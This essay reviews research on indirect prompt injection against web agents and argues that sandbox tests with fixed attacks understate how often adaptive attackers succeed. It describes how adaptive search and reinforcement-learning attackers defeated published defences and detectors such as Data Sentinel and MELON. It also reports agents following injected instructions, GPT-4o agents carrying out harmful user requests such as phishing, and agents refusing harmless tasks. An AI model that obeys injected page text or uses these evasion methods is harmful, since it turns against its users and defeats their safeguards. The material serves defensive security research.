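# Why sandboxed replays of the web may overstate how well AI agents resist adaptive attackers

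## How web agents are tested, and what a recorded page leaves out

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing prices, answering messages or booking a flight, by reading web pages and clicking, typing and submitting forms. Because the agent has to read what is on a page, anyone who can write on that page can add instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

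Developers usually measure the danger in a sandbox, a closed environment where software can run without affecting the outside world. Many sandboxes for web agents serve recorded or copied pages instead of live sites. Most of the attacks in them are fixed, meaning that someone wrote them before the test and nobody revises them when they fail. These tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and people read a low rate as a sign of robustness. But on the live web, sites respond at the time of the visit, and an attacker whose text fails today can post a better version tomorrow. How well the sandbox rate predicts that attacker's success depends on what the sandbox keeps fixed.

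### The loop, and where hostile text gets in

Nearly all web agents run the same short loop, which Ying, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, a security benchmark, write out formally. At step $t$, software captures the page as an observation $o_t$. In their set-up this is a screenshot with a numbered box around everything clickable, plus a list of those elements and their visible text. The model $M$ takes in the user's goal $G$, the observation, and the history $H_{t-1}$ of earlier observations and actions. It produces some written reasoning $c_t$ and an action $a_t$:

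$$c_t, a_t = M(G, o_t, H_{t-1})$$

The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the agent judges the task complete or runs out of steps. Other agents see the page in other forms. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark of how agents cope when sites change their design, lets agents read a page as HTML, a plain screenshot, a marked screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers.

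An attacker can tamper with either $G$ or $o_t$. If $G$ is malicious, the agent's own instructions are hostile, which is a different problem. Indirect prompt injection uses $o_t$. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed kettle under $30 in an online shop, and one review contains an instruction for AI assistants to open the account page first and change the delivery address. The shop and the user are both honest, but the agent cannot do its job without reading reviews, and the malicious one reaches the model through the same channel as the rest. If the agent complies, its next observation is the account page, and the injected instruction may stay in the history and influence later steps.

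How long hostile text stays in an agent's context depends on the agent's memory. A full history can be too long for a model to take in, so Ishmam and Marino keep only the latest observation and the agent's own earlier responses. In an agent like that, hostile text remains after the agent leaves the page only if the agent has copied it into a response.

### Five places to run a test

*WebRetriever* (2026) divides web agent benchmarks into offline and online. A finer division is more useful for security, which depends on what happens after the agent does something nobody planned for.

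The simplest test setting is a static snapshot of a web page. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks that crowd workers carried out on 137 real sites, with pages saved along the way. The agent sees a saved page, the task and the list of previous actions, and has to choose the next element and what to do with it. The benchmark scores each step separately, with the correct earlier actions filled in, so an agent that clicks wrongly at step three still gets the right page at step four. This works well for measuring skill, but it is a poor test of security because most of the harm in an injection comes after the first wrong click, and the test doesn't show what that click would lead to.

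A benchmark can also replay recorded traffic. A web archive file stores a server's responses, including scripts, and a replay program serves them to a real browser on request. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks this way. Menus open and date pickers work because the page's own code runs again. The paper lists three limits: a replay can't reproduce interactions that weren't recorded, sites that block bots are often hard to archive at all, and addresses containing timestamps or session numbers need special handling. Replay also only approximates the original visit. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) describes a way to check its accuracy by recording the same visit in several formats at once, then comparing the scripts that run on replay with those that ran during the visit.

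Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built working websites for *WebArena* using open-source software. They made a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system, filled them with data from their real counterparts, and wrote 812 tasks. An agent can post a comment on these sites and find it later. *WebArena* criticizes static collections for limiting agents to states that someone happened to cache.

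Security researchers have since adopted these self-hosted copies. Ying and colleagues describe WASP as a benchmark for prompt injection from malicious web content. It places hostile text in forum posts and code-project issues, where any ordinary user of the site could put it. It measures separately how often agents start the attacker's task and how often they finish it. The two rates can differ widely, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which one it is. Ying and colleagues also adapted six environments from the same family, wrote 330 adversarial scenarios from fixed templates, and tested nine models on them.

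Other testers invent the sites. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had AI models plan, build, roughen and check whole websites without human annotators, and kept 934 of the 1,260 resulting tasks. In *WebTrap Park*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer 1,226 security tasks on their own pages, covering harmful user requests, prompt injections and deceptive page designs. They describe this as testing in live web environments, and the pages do respond to the agent's browser. But the pages come from container images (packaged copies of a server and its files) that the researchers control, so the test runs in a sandbox, not on the live web in the ordinary sense. Ishmam and Marino's three sites are partly copied and partly invented. They are an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with real articles and products, and each has six front ends in the styles of different eras, so 231 goals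 make 1,386 tasks.

Finally, some benchmarks test agents on the live web. Yuan and colleagues count 15 sites in WebVoyager and 136 in Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks measure whether agents complete ordinary tasks, and neither includes attacks.

### Why testers prefer a closed environment

Ishmam and Marino argue against testing agents on live websites. The data behind a task can change, making the stored answer wrong. Nobody can reproduce a result exactly when the site's owner may update the site at any time. Anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, also interfere with automated tests and will probably get stricter. Zhou and colleagues give much the same reasons and add that the goal is to compare systems fairly over time.

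Web tasks go out of date quickly. Yuan and colleagues cite one check in which 12% of a sample of the tasks from Deng and colleagues had expired within a year, and another in which nearly half of the original set was out of date within two years.

Testing on live sites can also harm third parties. Srivastava and colleagues note that replay avoids write operations on real sites during a test. This matters far more when the test involves attacks. A tester who plants an injection among a real shop's reviews exposes every other customer's agent to it, and a diverted test agent may send real messages to real people. Containers remove both problems. Wu and colleagues give each task its own container, started from an identical image, so one agent's changes never reach another agent's test.

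Ishmam and Marino considered using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of past web pages, but rejected it for two reasons. It holds a finite set of recorded states, so an agent that goes outside them gets an error. The archive also limits how fast anyone can request pages.

These are good reasons when the goal is to rank two agents against each other, and a security benchmark that ignored them would be hard to defend. Using the same score to predict what will happen to one agent in real use is a different task.

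### The page as a function

A live page is the output of a program more than it is a document. One way to write this is

$$P = f(u, v, t, h)$$

where $u$ is the address, $v$ the visitor, $t$ the time and $h$ everything that has happened before. The visitor term takes in whatever the server can work out about who is asking: network location, browser, cookies, signs of automation. The history term covers this visitor's earlier clicks and also those of everyone else, including other agents on which an attack has already failed. (It is wider than the agent's own record $H$, which holds only what that agent saw and did.)

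A recorder $r$ who visits at time $t_0$, after following path $h_0$, saves the response $f(u, r, t_0, h_0)$ for each address $u$ along that path. A pure replay then returns the same response for that address regardless of who requests it, when they request it, or what they did beforehand. Only the address $u$ can still vary, and only among those recorded. The other settings restore some of the variation that the recording removes.

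| Setting | Address | Visitor | Time | Past interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static snapshot (Deng and colleagues) | Pages on the demonstrated path | The annotator | Moment of capture | Correct earlier actions, whatever the agent chose |
| Replayed traffic (Srivastava and colleagues) | Recorded addresses, an error elsewhere | The recorder | Moment of capture | Whatever the page's own scripts can redo |
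| Self-hosted copy (Zhou and colleagues) | Every page of the copy | Test accounts | Same starting point each run | The site responds, within one run |
| Invented site (Yuan and colleagues) | Every page the builder made | All visitors alike | Constant, apart from simulated delays | State kept in the browser |
| Live web | Whatever the site offers | Varies | Varies | Varies, with the attacker's revisions included |

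The era of a site's design can change an agent's score substantially, even without an attacker. Ishmam and Marino varied only the design era, keeping goals and content constant. One small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, working from marked screenshots, finished between 2.6% and 21.4% of its tasks depending on the version. These failures reflect the model's skill and are weak evidence about attacks, but they show how much a score can depend on a variable that a recording fixes at one value.

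The last argument matters most for an adaptive attacker, who knows or can probe the defence and revises the attack after seeing what fails. With such an attacker, the hostile part of the page on attempt $k$ depends on what happened in attempts 1 to $k-1$. A self-hosted shop updates its basket when the agent adds a kettle, but the hostile review on the page stays the same from the first run to the hundredth.

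Sandboxed tests usually use fixed attacks, but they don't have to. A tester can let an attacking program rewrite the review between runs inside the closed environment, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% from adaptive attacks. It is harder to simulate a hostile server that chooses which visitors to attack, because the tester has to know how it chooses them.

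### The average attack and the best one

Take one environment, one agent with its defences, and one definition of success. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ works. A benchmark with $n$ fixed attacks estimates their average, $\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p(a_i)$. An attacker who knows the defence has no interest in averages and looks for the highest $p(a)$ in the set $B$ of everything he is able to write. If the benchmark's attacks all belong to $B$, then

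$$\max_{a \in B} p(a) \;\ge\; \max_i p(a_i) \;\ge\; \bar p$$

The first step holds because adding options cannot lower a maximum, and the second holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. If the informed attacker finds nothing better, they can still use the most successful attack from the benchmark.

The condition about $B$ matters, however, because some benchmark attacks need powers that a given attacker lacks. For their attacks through the page, Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the web environment and can add pop-ups to it. Someone who can only leave a comment cannot do that, so a benchmark full of pop-ups might well overstate the danger from that attacker. The maximum also reflects the strongest attack that exists, and a real attacker who has only a few tries and cannot see the agent's reasoning may fall well short of it.

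Suppose an agent falls for 4 out of 200 fixed attacks in a sandbox, a rate of 2%. If an attacker gets ten independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. If knowing the defence raises the chance to 20% per try, that probability becomes $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, even though the agent and its sandbox score are unchanged.

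The ten tries are probably not independent. They all face the same defence, and a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, so failures tend to cluster. With a 2% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in ten ranges from 2%, if the tries always succeed or fail together, to 20%, if no two ever succeed together. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore near the top of the range. However, an attacker who learns from failed tries raises the chance of success on later ones.

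The 2% average also doesn't show whether success is spread evenly across the 200 attacks or concentrated in a few. Each attack might have the same small chance of working, in which case an attacker who sticks to them can only keep trying. Or four might work every time and the other 196 never, and then anyone who finds one of the four can use it reliably against every user of the same agent. With only 200 attacks, four successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

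Average attack success rates appear to hide a good deal of variation. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that injections succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. It also reports that small changes to the interface or context had large effects. An attacker who can test such changes will keep the ones that make the attack succeed more often.

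Recording also introduces an error that doesn't depend on attackers adapting. Some sites use cloaking, serving different content at the same address depending on who appears to be visiting, and researchers have measured it on real hostile sites. If half of 100 hostile pages show the recorder a clean copy, the archive holds 50 hostile pages and 50 harmless ones. An agent that falls for one hostile page in ten would then fail on 10 of the 100 pages live but only 5 in the replay. In general, if a share $c$ of hostile pages cloak themselves from the recorder, the replay contains $1-c$ of the true hazard, provided that cloaked pages are as dangerous as the rest, on average. They may well be more dangerous, since their owners took the extra trouble to hide them. This calculation applies to archives of hostile pages collected from the web. Testers who write the attacks themselves know where they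 are, so cloaking doesn't hide any from them, but their tests don't cover cloaking either.

### Why the live figure can also come out lower

All of this points towards sandboxes that flatter the agent. The inequality, though, compares attacks within one environment, and a move to the live web changes the environment as well. A rough accounting of harm per page visited is

$$\text{harm} = e \cdot p \cdot q \cdot (1 - s)$$

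with $e$ the share of visited pages that are hostile, $p$ the chance that a hostile page diverts the agent, $q$ the chance that a diverted agent manages to finish the attacker's errand, and $s$ the chance that some safeguard steps in. A typical sandbox test sets $e$ to 1, since every trial contains an attack, and often has no safeguards beyond the model's own training.

Agents may rarely encounter hostile pages, so harm can be rare even when attacks often succeed. Suppose an adaptive attacker diverts and exploits the agent on 20% of hostile pages, ten times the sandbox rate, but only one page in 10,000 is hostile. The harm rate is then 0.002% per page, a thousandth of the sandbox's 2%. Both figures can be right, because the sandbox rate covers only hostile pages and the harm rate covers all pages. A company counting incidents across all its users needs the lower figure. For a person whom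 an attacker has singled out, exposure $e$ is much nearer to 1, and other users' low exposure does not reduce that person's risk.

Real pages are also harder to operate. Yuan and colleagues argue that controlled sites overstate how robust agents are at ordinary tasks because they leave out pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. But the same obstacles can hinder attacks, because a hijacked agent has to get past them to complete the attacker's task.

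The effect was visible in 2025. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of Srivastava and colleagues' development tasks set on synthetic pages and 62% of those set on recordings of real pages. Yuan and colleagues cite a wider gap between two live benchmarks. The agent Browser Use scored about 90% on WebVoyager and 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers a broader set of sites. Agents have improved since, so their clumsiness offers less protection against attacks. It never helped much when the harmful step takes place on the attacker's own page, because the attacker can make that page as easy to use as he likes.

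The remaining term, $s$, accounts for safeguards. Commercial products may ask the user to confirm a payment, refuse certain sites, or run a second model that screens pages for injections, and a test of the model alone omits these protections. Results also depend heavily on the agent framework, the software that feeds pages to a model and carries out its actions. Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 model inside several frameworks and found that prompt injections succeeded in about 34% of trials in Agent-E and about 55% in Skyvern-AI. A score for o3 alone would not have predicted either rate. An adaptive attacker can study safeguards too, so estimating $s$ with fixed attacks has the same weakness as estimating $p$ with them.

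## The same harmful requests on mock sites and real sites

Few experiments change only the site while keeping the agent and the request the same. Chiang, Lee and colleagues ran one as part of *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025). They tested OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, running on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it ten harmful requests, such as sending a phishing email or posting insults under a teenager's Instagram post, and ran each three times on mock sites and three times on real ones.

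The requests and the mock sites come from BrowserART, a test set published by Kumar and colleagues in 2024 with pages that imitate Gmail, Instagram, LinkedIn and other platforms. Chiang and colleagues compared these with the real platforms, dropping any type of request that had no real site to test on. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), BrowserART attacks with no trick in the wording had already succeeded against GPT-4o 74% of the time when it was operating a browser on the mock sites, compared with 12% in a chat window.

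### What happened in the 60 runs

Chiang and colleagues sorted the results into five levels, mostly by hand. In a clear denial, the agent refuses and stops at once. In a soft denial, it refuses at some point but still takes at least one action towards the goal. In a non-denial, it keeps acting and never refuses. Every run falls into exactly one of these three levels, and the other two are subsets of non-denial. Some non-denials include a complete harmful plan, which the human graders checked by following it, and some of those runs end in a completed harmful action.

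The paper gives percentages, which convert to these counts out of 30:

| Outcome | Mock sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear denial | 16 (53.3%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Soft denial | 0 | 7 (23.3%) |
| Non-denial | 14 (46.7%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Non-denials with a workable harmful plan | 10 (33.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Plans that ended in a completed harmful action | 10 (33.3%) | 1 (3.3%) |

The agent refused far more often on the mock sites than on the real ones. Chiang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because chatbots comply more readily with a dangerous request when it is framed as fiction, and an agent that recognizes a mock site might also treat it as harmless. The agent did seem to recognize some mock sites, since its written reasoning sometimes described the page as a mock-up of Gmail.

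This is weak evidence against the leniency idea, because moving to a real site changes much more than whether the page looks fake. Chiang and colleagues suggest that real pages are more complex and varied, which makes it harder for the agent to judge a request. An appendix also gives a prefix for harmful requests, which tells the agent that it is in a sandbox and that its actions affect nobody. Chiang and colleagues don't specify which runs used this prefix. If they all did, the agent had the same assurance on the real Gmail as on the fake one, so the comparison barely tests whether agents recognize mock sites as fake. GPT-4o is also a poor guide to how well newer models recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

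Part of the drop in refusals may come from how runs are sorted into levels. Chiang and colleagues describe runs in which the agent refused, then ran into a login error or a button it couldn't find, and then tried again with a new plan. These runs count as soft denials, and they happened mostly on real sites, where such obstacles are common. Counting every run in which the agent refused at some point gives 16 on mock sites and 10 on real ones. This gap is much smaller than 16 to 3, and with 30 runs on each type of site, it could be due to chance.

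### Why the mock sites erred in both directions

The share of runs that end in harm is the product of three fractions: how often the agent goes along with the request, how often it then forms a workable plan, and how often it carries the plan out.

$$\text{mock: } \frac{14}{30}\cdot\frac{10}{14}\cdot\frac{10}{10}=\frac{10}{30} \qquad \text{real: } \frac{20}{30}\cdot\frac{9}{20}\cdot\frac{1}{9}=\frac{1}{30}$$

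The agent went along with more requests on the real sites, but it completed only one of its nine harmful plans there, compared with all ten on the mock sites. Chiang and colleagues explain that it struggled to navigate the real sites' more complicated pages. The mock sites therefore made this agent look both better at refusing and more destructive than it was. Refusals alone and completed actions alone would support opposite conclusions about whether sandboxes make agents look safer than they are.

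The drop in harm on the real sites reflects the agent's lack of skill at carrying out its plans, and skill improves with each new model. If the agent had carried out all nine of its plans on the real sites, the harm rate would have been 9 in 30, almost the same as on the mock sites. So the mock figure overstated the harm this agent could do in early 2025, but it may have been a decent forecast for a more skilful agent that refused no more often.

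The sample is too small to say much about the size of either effect. If all 30 runs on each side were independent, chance would produce a gap in clear denials as large as 16 to 3 less than once in a thousand comparisons. But there were only ten requests, and a model tends to respond similarly each time it gets the same request. If the three runs of each request always agreed, the agent refused about five of the ten requests on mock sites and one on real sites, so about four requests changed, all in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, four would all go the same way one time in eight. For completed harm, about three requests would have changed, and three would all go the same way one time in four. The published totals don't show how the runs of each request split, so the probability of getting such results by chance is somewhere between the figures for independent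 runs and those for runs that always agree.

The harmful requests in the experiment also come from users, not from web pages. A model's training to refuse harmful requests should stop an agent when a user asks for a phishing email, but resisting an injection depends on telling the user's instructions apart from text on a page. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, so the fall from 53% to 10% doesn't measure a change in how often injections succeed. The finding about skill applies better to injections, since a hijacked agent faces the same obstacles.

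Ying and colleagues ran a similar check with newer models on the live versions of Amazon and Wikipedia. They used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training, and hostile clauses added to the end of a user's request. GPT-5 achieved the attacker's goal in 20% of jailbreak trials on Wikipedia and 40% on Amazon, compared with an average of 40% across their six simulated sites. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, did so more often on live sites (60% on both) than in simulation (47%). The agents still completed a substantial share of the attacks on live sites, which fits the idea that clumsiness protected GPT-4o's users and offers less protection with better agents. This evidence is weak, partly because the simulated averages cover different sites. Also, although Ying and colleagues report 20 trials per setting, every live figure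 is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each is based on only five distinct tasks.

### How well agents now operate live sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, the usual measure of this skill, which has 300 tasks on live sites. The benchmark combines reused and rewritten older tasks with 75 new ones, and it excludes sites with bot protection that would stop an agent. Six agents started each task from a given page and were told not to use Google, and at least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%.

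These scores are far below the roughly 90% that some agents had reached on WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live sites, but WebVoyager was easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark failed tasks as successful when agents claimed to have completed them.

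Comparisons between closed and live sites don't show that agents consistently score lower on live ones. Xue and colleagues cite a human-judged score of 55.1% for a Claude 3.7 agent on the self-hosted sites of WebArena, almost the same as the 56.3% on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a higher score for GPT-5.4 on the live benchmark, with 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 67.3% on a revised WebArena. The tasks and the judging also differ in both pairs, which could easily affect the scores more than whether the sites are live.

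Scores on live sites have risen quickly. The best of 22 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used GPT-5 and reached 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web. A year later, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.1% for GPT-5.4 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5, with an agent that controls the browser by writing commands and code. *CUAWright* used the benchmark's official automatic judge, which Xue and colleagues found agrees with people about 85% of the time, so a difference of one or two points means little.

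Most of these tasks ask the agent to find something, whereas an attacker usually wants it to send, buy or change something. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of action with 153 tasks, such as placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. Its software lets the agent work on the real site and blocks the final request before it reaches the server. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Agents ran into bot checks, refused harmless tasks that had real consequences, or stopped before the last step.

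Newer models still struggle to complete such work to a high standard. In a November 2026 test for *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 8 of 25 everyday tasks on the live web, although its average score was 78.4. These results are probably a better guide to how often a hijacked agent completes the attacker's task than the 90% score on Online-Mind2Web. But they don't separate failures due to lack of skill from failures due to caution, and an attacker can try to persuade an agent to be less cautious.

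Failures on live sites also combine what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. In the runs for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 cloned websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. An agent blocked that often can't score above 62%, so the teams reporting close to 90% must have met far less blocking or used a version of the benchmark with fewer protected sites. The visitor's identity, which is fixed in a recording, can evidently shift a live score by tens of points.

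### The missing test of injections

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same injection on both a copied website and its live original. Ying and colleagues kept their page attacks off Amazon and Wikipedia because they couldn't control the live content. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small agent against an adapting attacker in a simulated web, where a model predicts what each page will look like after each action. The study confirmed in a real browser, on its own test pages, that the agent had become better at ordinary tasks, but it measured all the attacks inside the simulator.

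There are good reasons for the gap. *SafeSearch* (2025), a security test for search agents, rules out attacks on the real web because they could harm live search services. Looking for hostile pages that already exist is slow, and finding none would not show that an agent can resist them. Test accounts let researchers go further. *LivePI* (2026) gave an agent a live browser, a Gmail test account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small real balance. It argues that a simulation can record an attempt to send a dangerous email but may miss whether the email was authorised or delivered.

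The closest to a matched test is *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that review code on GitHub, where an outsider can hide instructions in a proposed change to a project. *GitInject* compared results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task in its own temporary projects on live GitHub and in three simulators. Fourteen attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, predicted 12 successes, so its overall rate of 17% was close to the true 20%. But only four of those 12 predictions were right, and it missed the other ten attacks that worked. The other two simulators predicted that every attack would fail.

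The errors came from differences between GitHub's real machines and the simulated ones. On the real machines, one standard step leaves a login credential on disk, where a hijacked agent can read it, but the simulated machines had no such file. The real machines also stopped some thefts by blocking outgoing traffic that the simulators allowed. Isbarov and colleagues chose most of their tasks to expose differences like these, so the error rates show that a simulator can both miss attacks that would work and count attacks that would fail, but not how often it does so in general.

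Another of their attacks worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. It never started from an outsider's account, because GitHub then leaves out information that the automated job needs. A tester who tried it only as the owner would have reported a serious vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

A matched test for browser agents now looks feasible. *WebHarbor* includes a clone of every site in Online-Mind2Web, and Zhang and colleagues' interception method can stop a harmful request before it reaches a live server. The remaining difficulty is shielding other visitors from the injection, and projects such as SusBench and WAREX have begun to place controlled manipulations on real sites.

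## Published defences re-tested by attackers who knew them

Moving an agent from a copied site to a live one changes many things at once. A simpler test changes only the attacker, replacing fixed attacks with adaptive ones while keeping the same sandbox and agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) did this for 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90%.

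Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injections and two to stop jailbreaks. Eight of the ten prompt-injection defences were attacked in AgentDojo, the simulator that came closest to the true rate in the GitHub comparison. AgentDojo gives an agent tools for an invented workplace, with email, chat and travel bookings, and puts hostile text in a tool's output. The agent doesn't browse the web, but hostile text reaches the model much as it would from a web page.

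### Four ways to search for an attack

All four attack methods repeatedly propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system and build the next batch from the promising ones. The methods differ in what the attacker needs to know and how much he learns from a failure.

Gradient-based search requires access to the model's internals. It estimates how swapping each token (a word fragment that the model reads as one unit) would change the probability of the output the attacker wants. These estimates are detailed but often a poor guide, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. The standard version also needs about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable and used it on only one defence.

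Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker. In each session, this model wrote a text, received the defended system's output and a score, and then tried again, for five rounds in total. They ran 32 sessions per test case and adjusted the attacking model to favour the texts that scored best. The attack doesn't require the target's weights, but for several defences the score used the probabilities the target assigned to particular words, which not every commercial service reveals.

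The third method is a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time. A second model reads the target's responses and rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because marking attempts only as "failed" would not show which ones to build on. Nasr and colleagues call this random search in their abstract, though it works more like selective breeding. The search needs only the system's outputs and, if the defence is a detector, the detector's confidence score. They capped it at 800 queries per scenario.

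More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They typed hostile text into a web form and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. This gave them good feedback, but they knew less than the term "adaptive" might suggest, because the organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants whether a defence was running.

### What happened to the defences

Defences that train the model to ignore injections weakened the most. In published results for MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, in every case tested, mostly by imitating the format of higher-level instructions. It also beat Data Sentinel, which had reported almost no missed attacks. Data Sentinel asks a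 detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a missing word as a sign of hijacking. The attacker's simple attempts early in training all failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and soon refined them into a text that left the secret word intact but changed the task.

For most of the other defences, Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack themselves on the same models:

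| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
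| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The medians count only scenarios that the search eventually broke, so they make the attack look somewhat cheaper than it was.

The fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 0% of scenarios, whether the model had any of the defences or none. Testing Spotlighting on that model with the fixed attack would therefore have produced a perfect result that had nothing to do with Spotlighting. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model and in about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard, so some of these defences do help, though far less than their published rates imply. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5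 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it treats the call as coming from the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of the defence, it found texts that took effect only in the run with the user's actual request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

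People did even better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison slightly favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search had a single run. The most successful person who tried all 29 broke 75% of them.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, each of which relies on a model, either the agent or a detector, to recognize hostile text or ignore it. But they left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its list of steps before reading any untrusted content. Injected text can't add a step to a finished plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios they chose. Such designs suit fewer tasks, because a web agent often has to read a page before it can know what to click.

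The same pattern had already appeared in research on image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke a series of published defences against images altered to fool a classifier, many of which had looked strong against the attacks in their own papers. Training on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect against new ones, and only training that included a continual search for new attacks gave meaningful protection. Language models are harder to assess in one respect, because text does not yet have an equivalent of the standard algorithm for images, which needs little compute and finds attacks better than any person can. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works.

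### How much knowing the defence adds

Compared with a fixed attack, an adaptive one has usually been optimized more and aimed at a particular defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) separate these two differences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight injection defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and got past each one more than half the time.

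One of the eight defences was a filter that blocks improbable text, such as the gibberish that gradient search tends to produce. Against the Vicuna agent with this filter, attack strings optimized without regard to it succeeded in 24% of cases, while strings also optimized to read plausibly succeeded in 76%. Another defence paraphrases incoming text to break up such strings. On Llama3-8B, the attack success rate against this defence rose from 8% to 54% once the attack accounted for the paraphrasing. A tester can therefore run a well-known, compute-intensive attack algorithm and still overestimate a defence if the algorithm doesn't take that defence into account. Zhan and colleagues had full access to small models, used 100 test cases and attacked one defence at a time, so their results are a poor forecast for a commercial product with several layers of defence.

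In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes a re-test of AgentDojo on a stronger model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on that benchmark. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office and holding back others. On the held-back tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although nobody had adapted it to them.

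Adapting an attack doesn't always help. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

### People as attackers

Microsoft and several partners ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different attack texts. Each submission was one email intended to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The organizers explained how each defence worked and told participants which steps of an attack had succeeded, but withheld the assistant's replies and the exact names of its tools.

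Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded from start to finish. Of roughly 371,000 emails in the first phase, about 180,000 reached the model undetected, 7,200 of those triggered the email tool, and 3,000 got the right content sent to the right address. Attackers faced a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the model. Emails that a detector caught would have triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that got through, presumably because blunt commands are both more effective and easier to spot.

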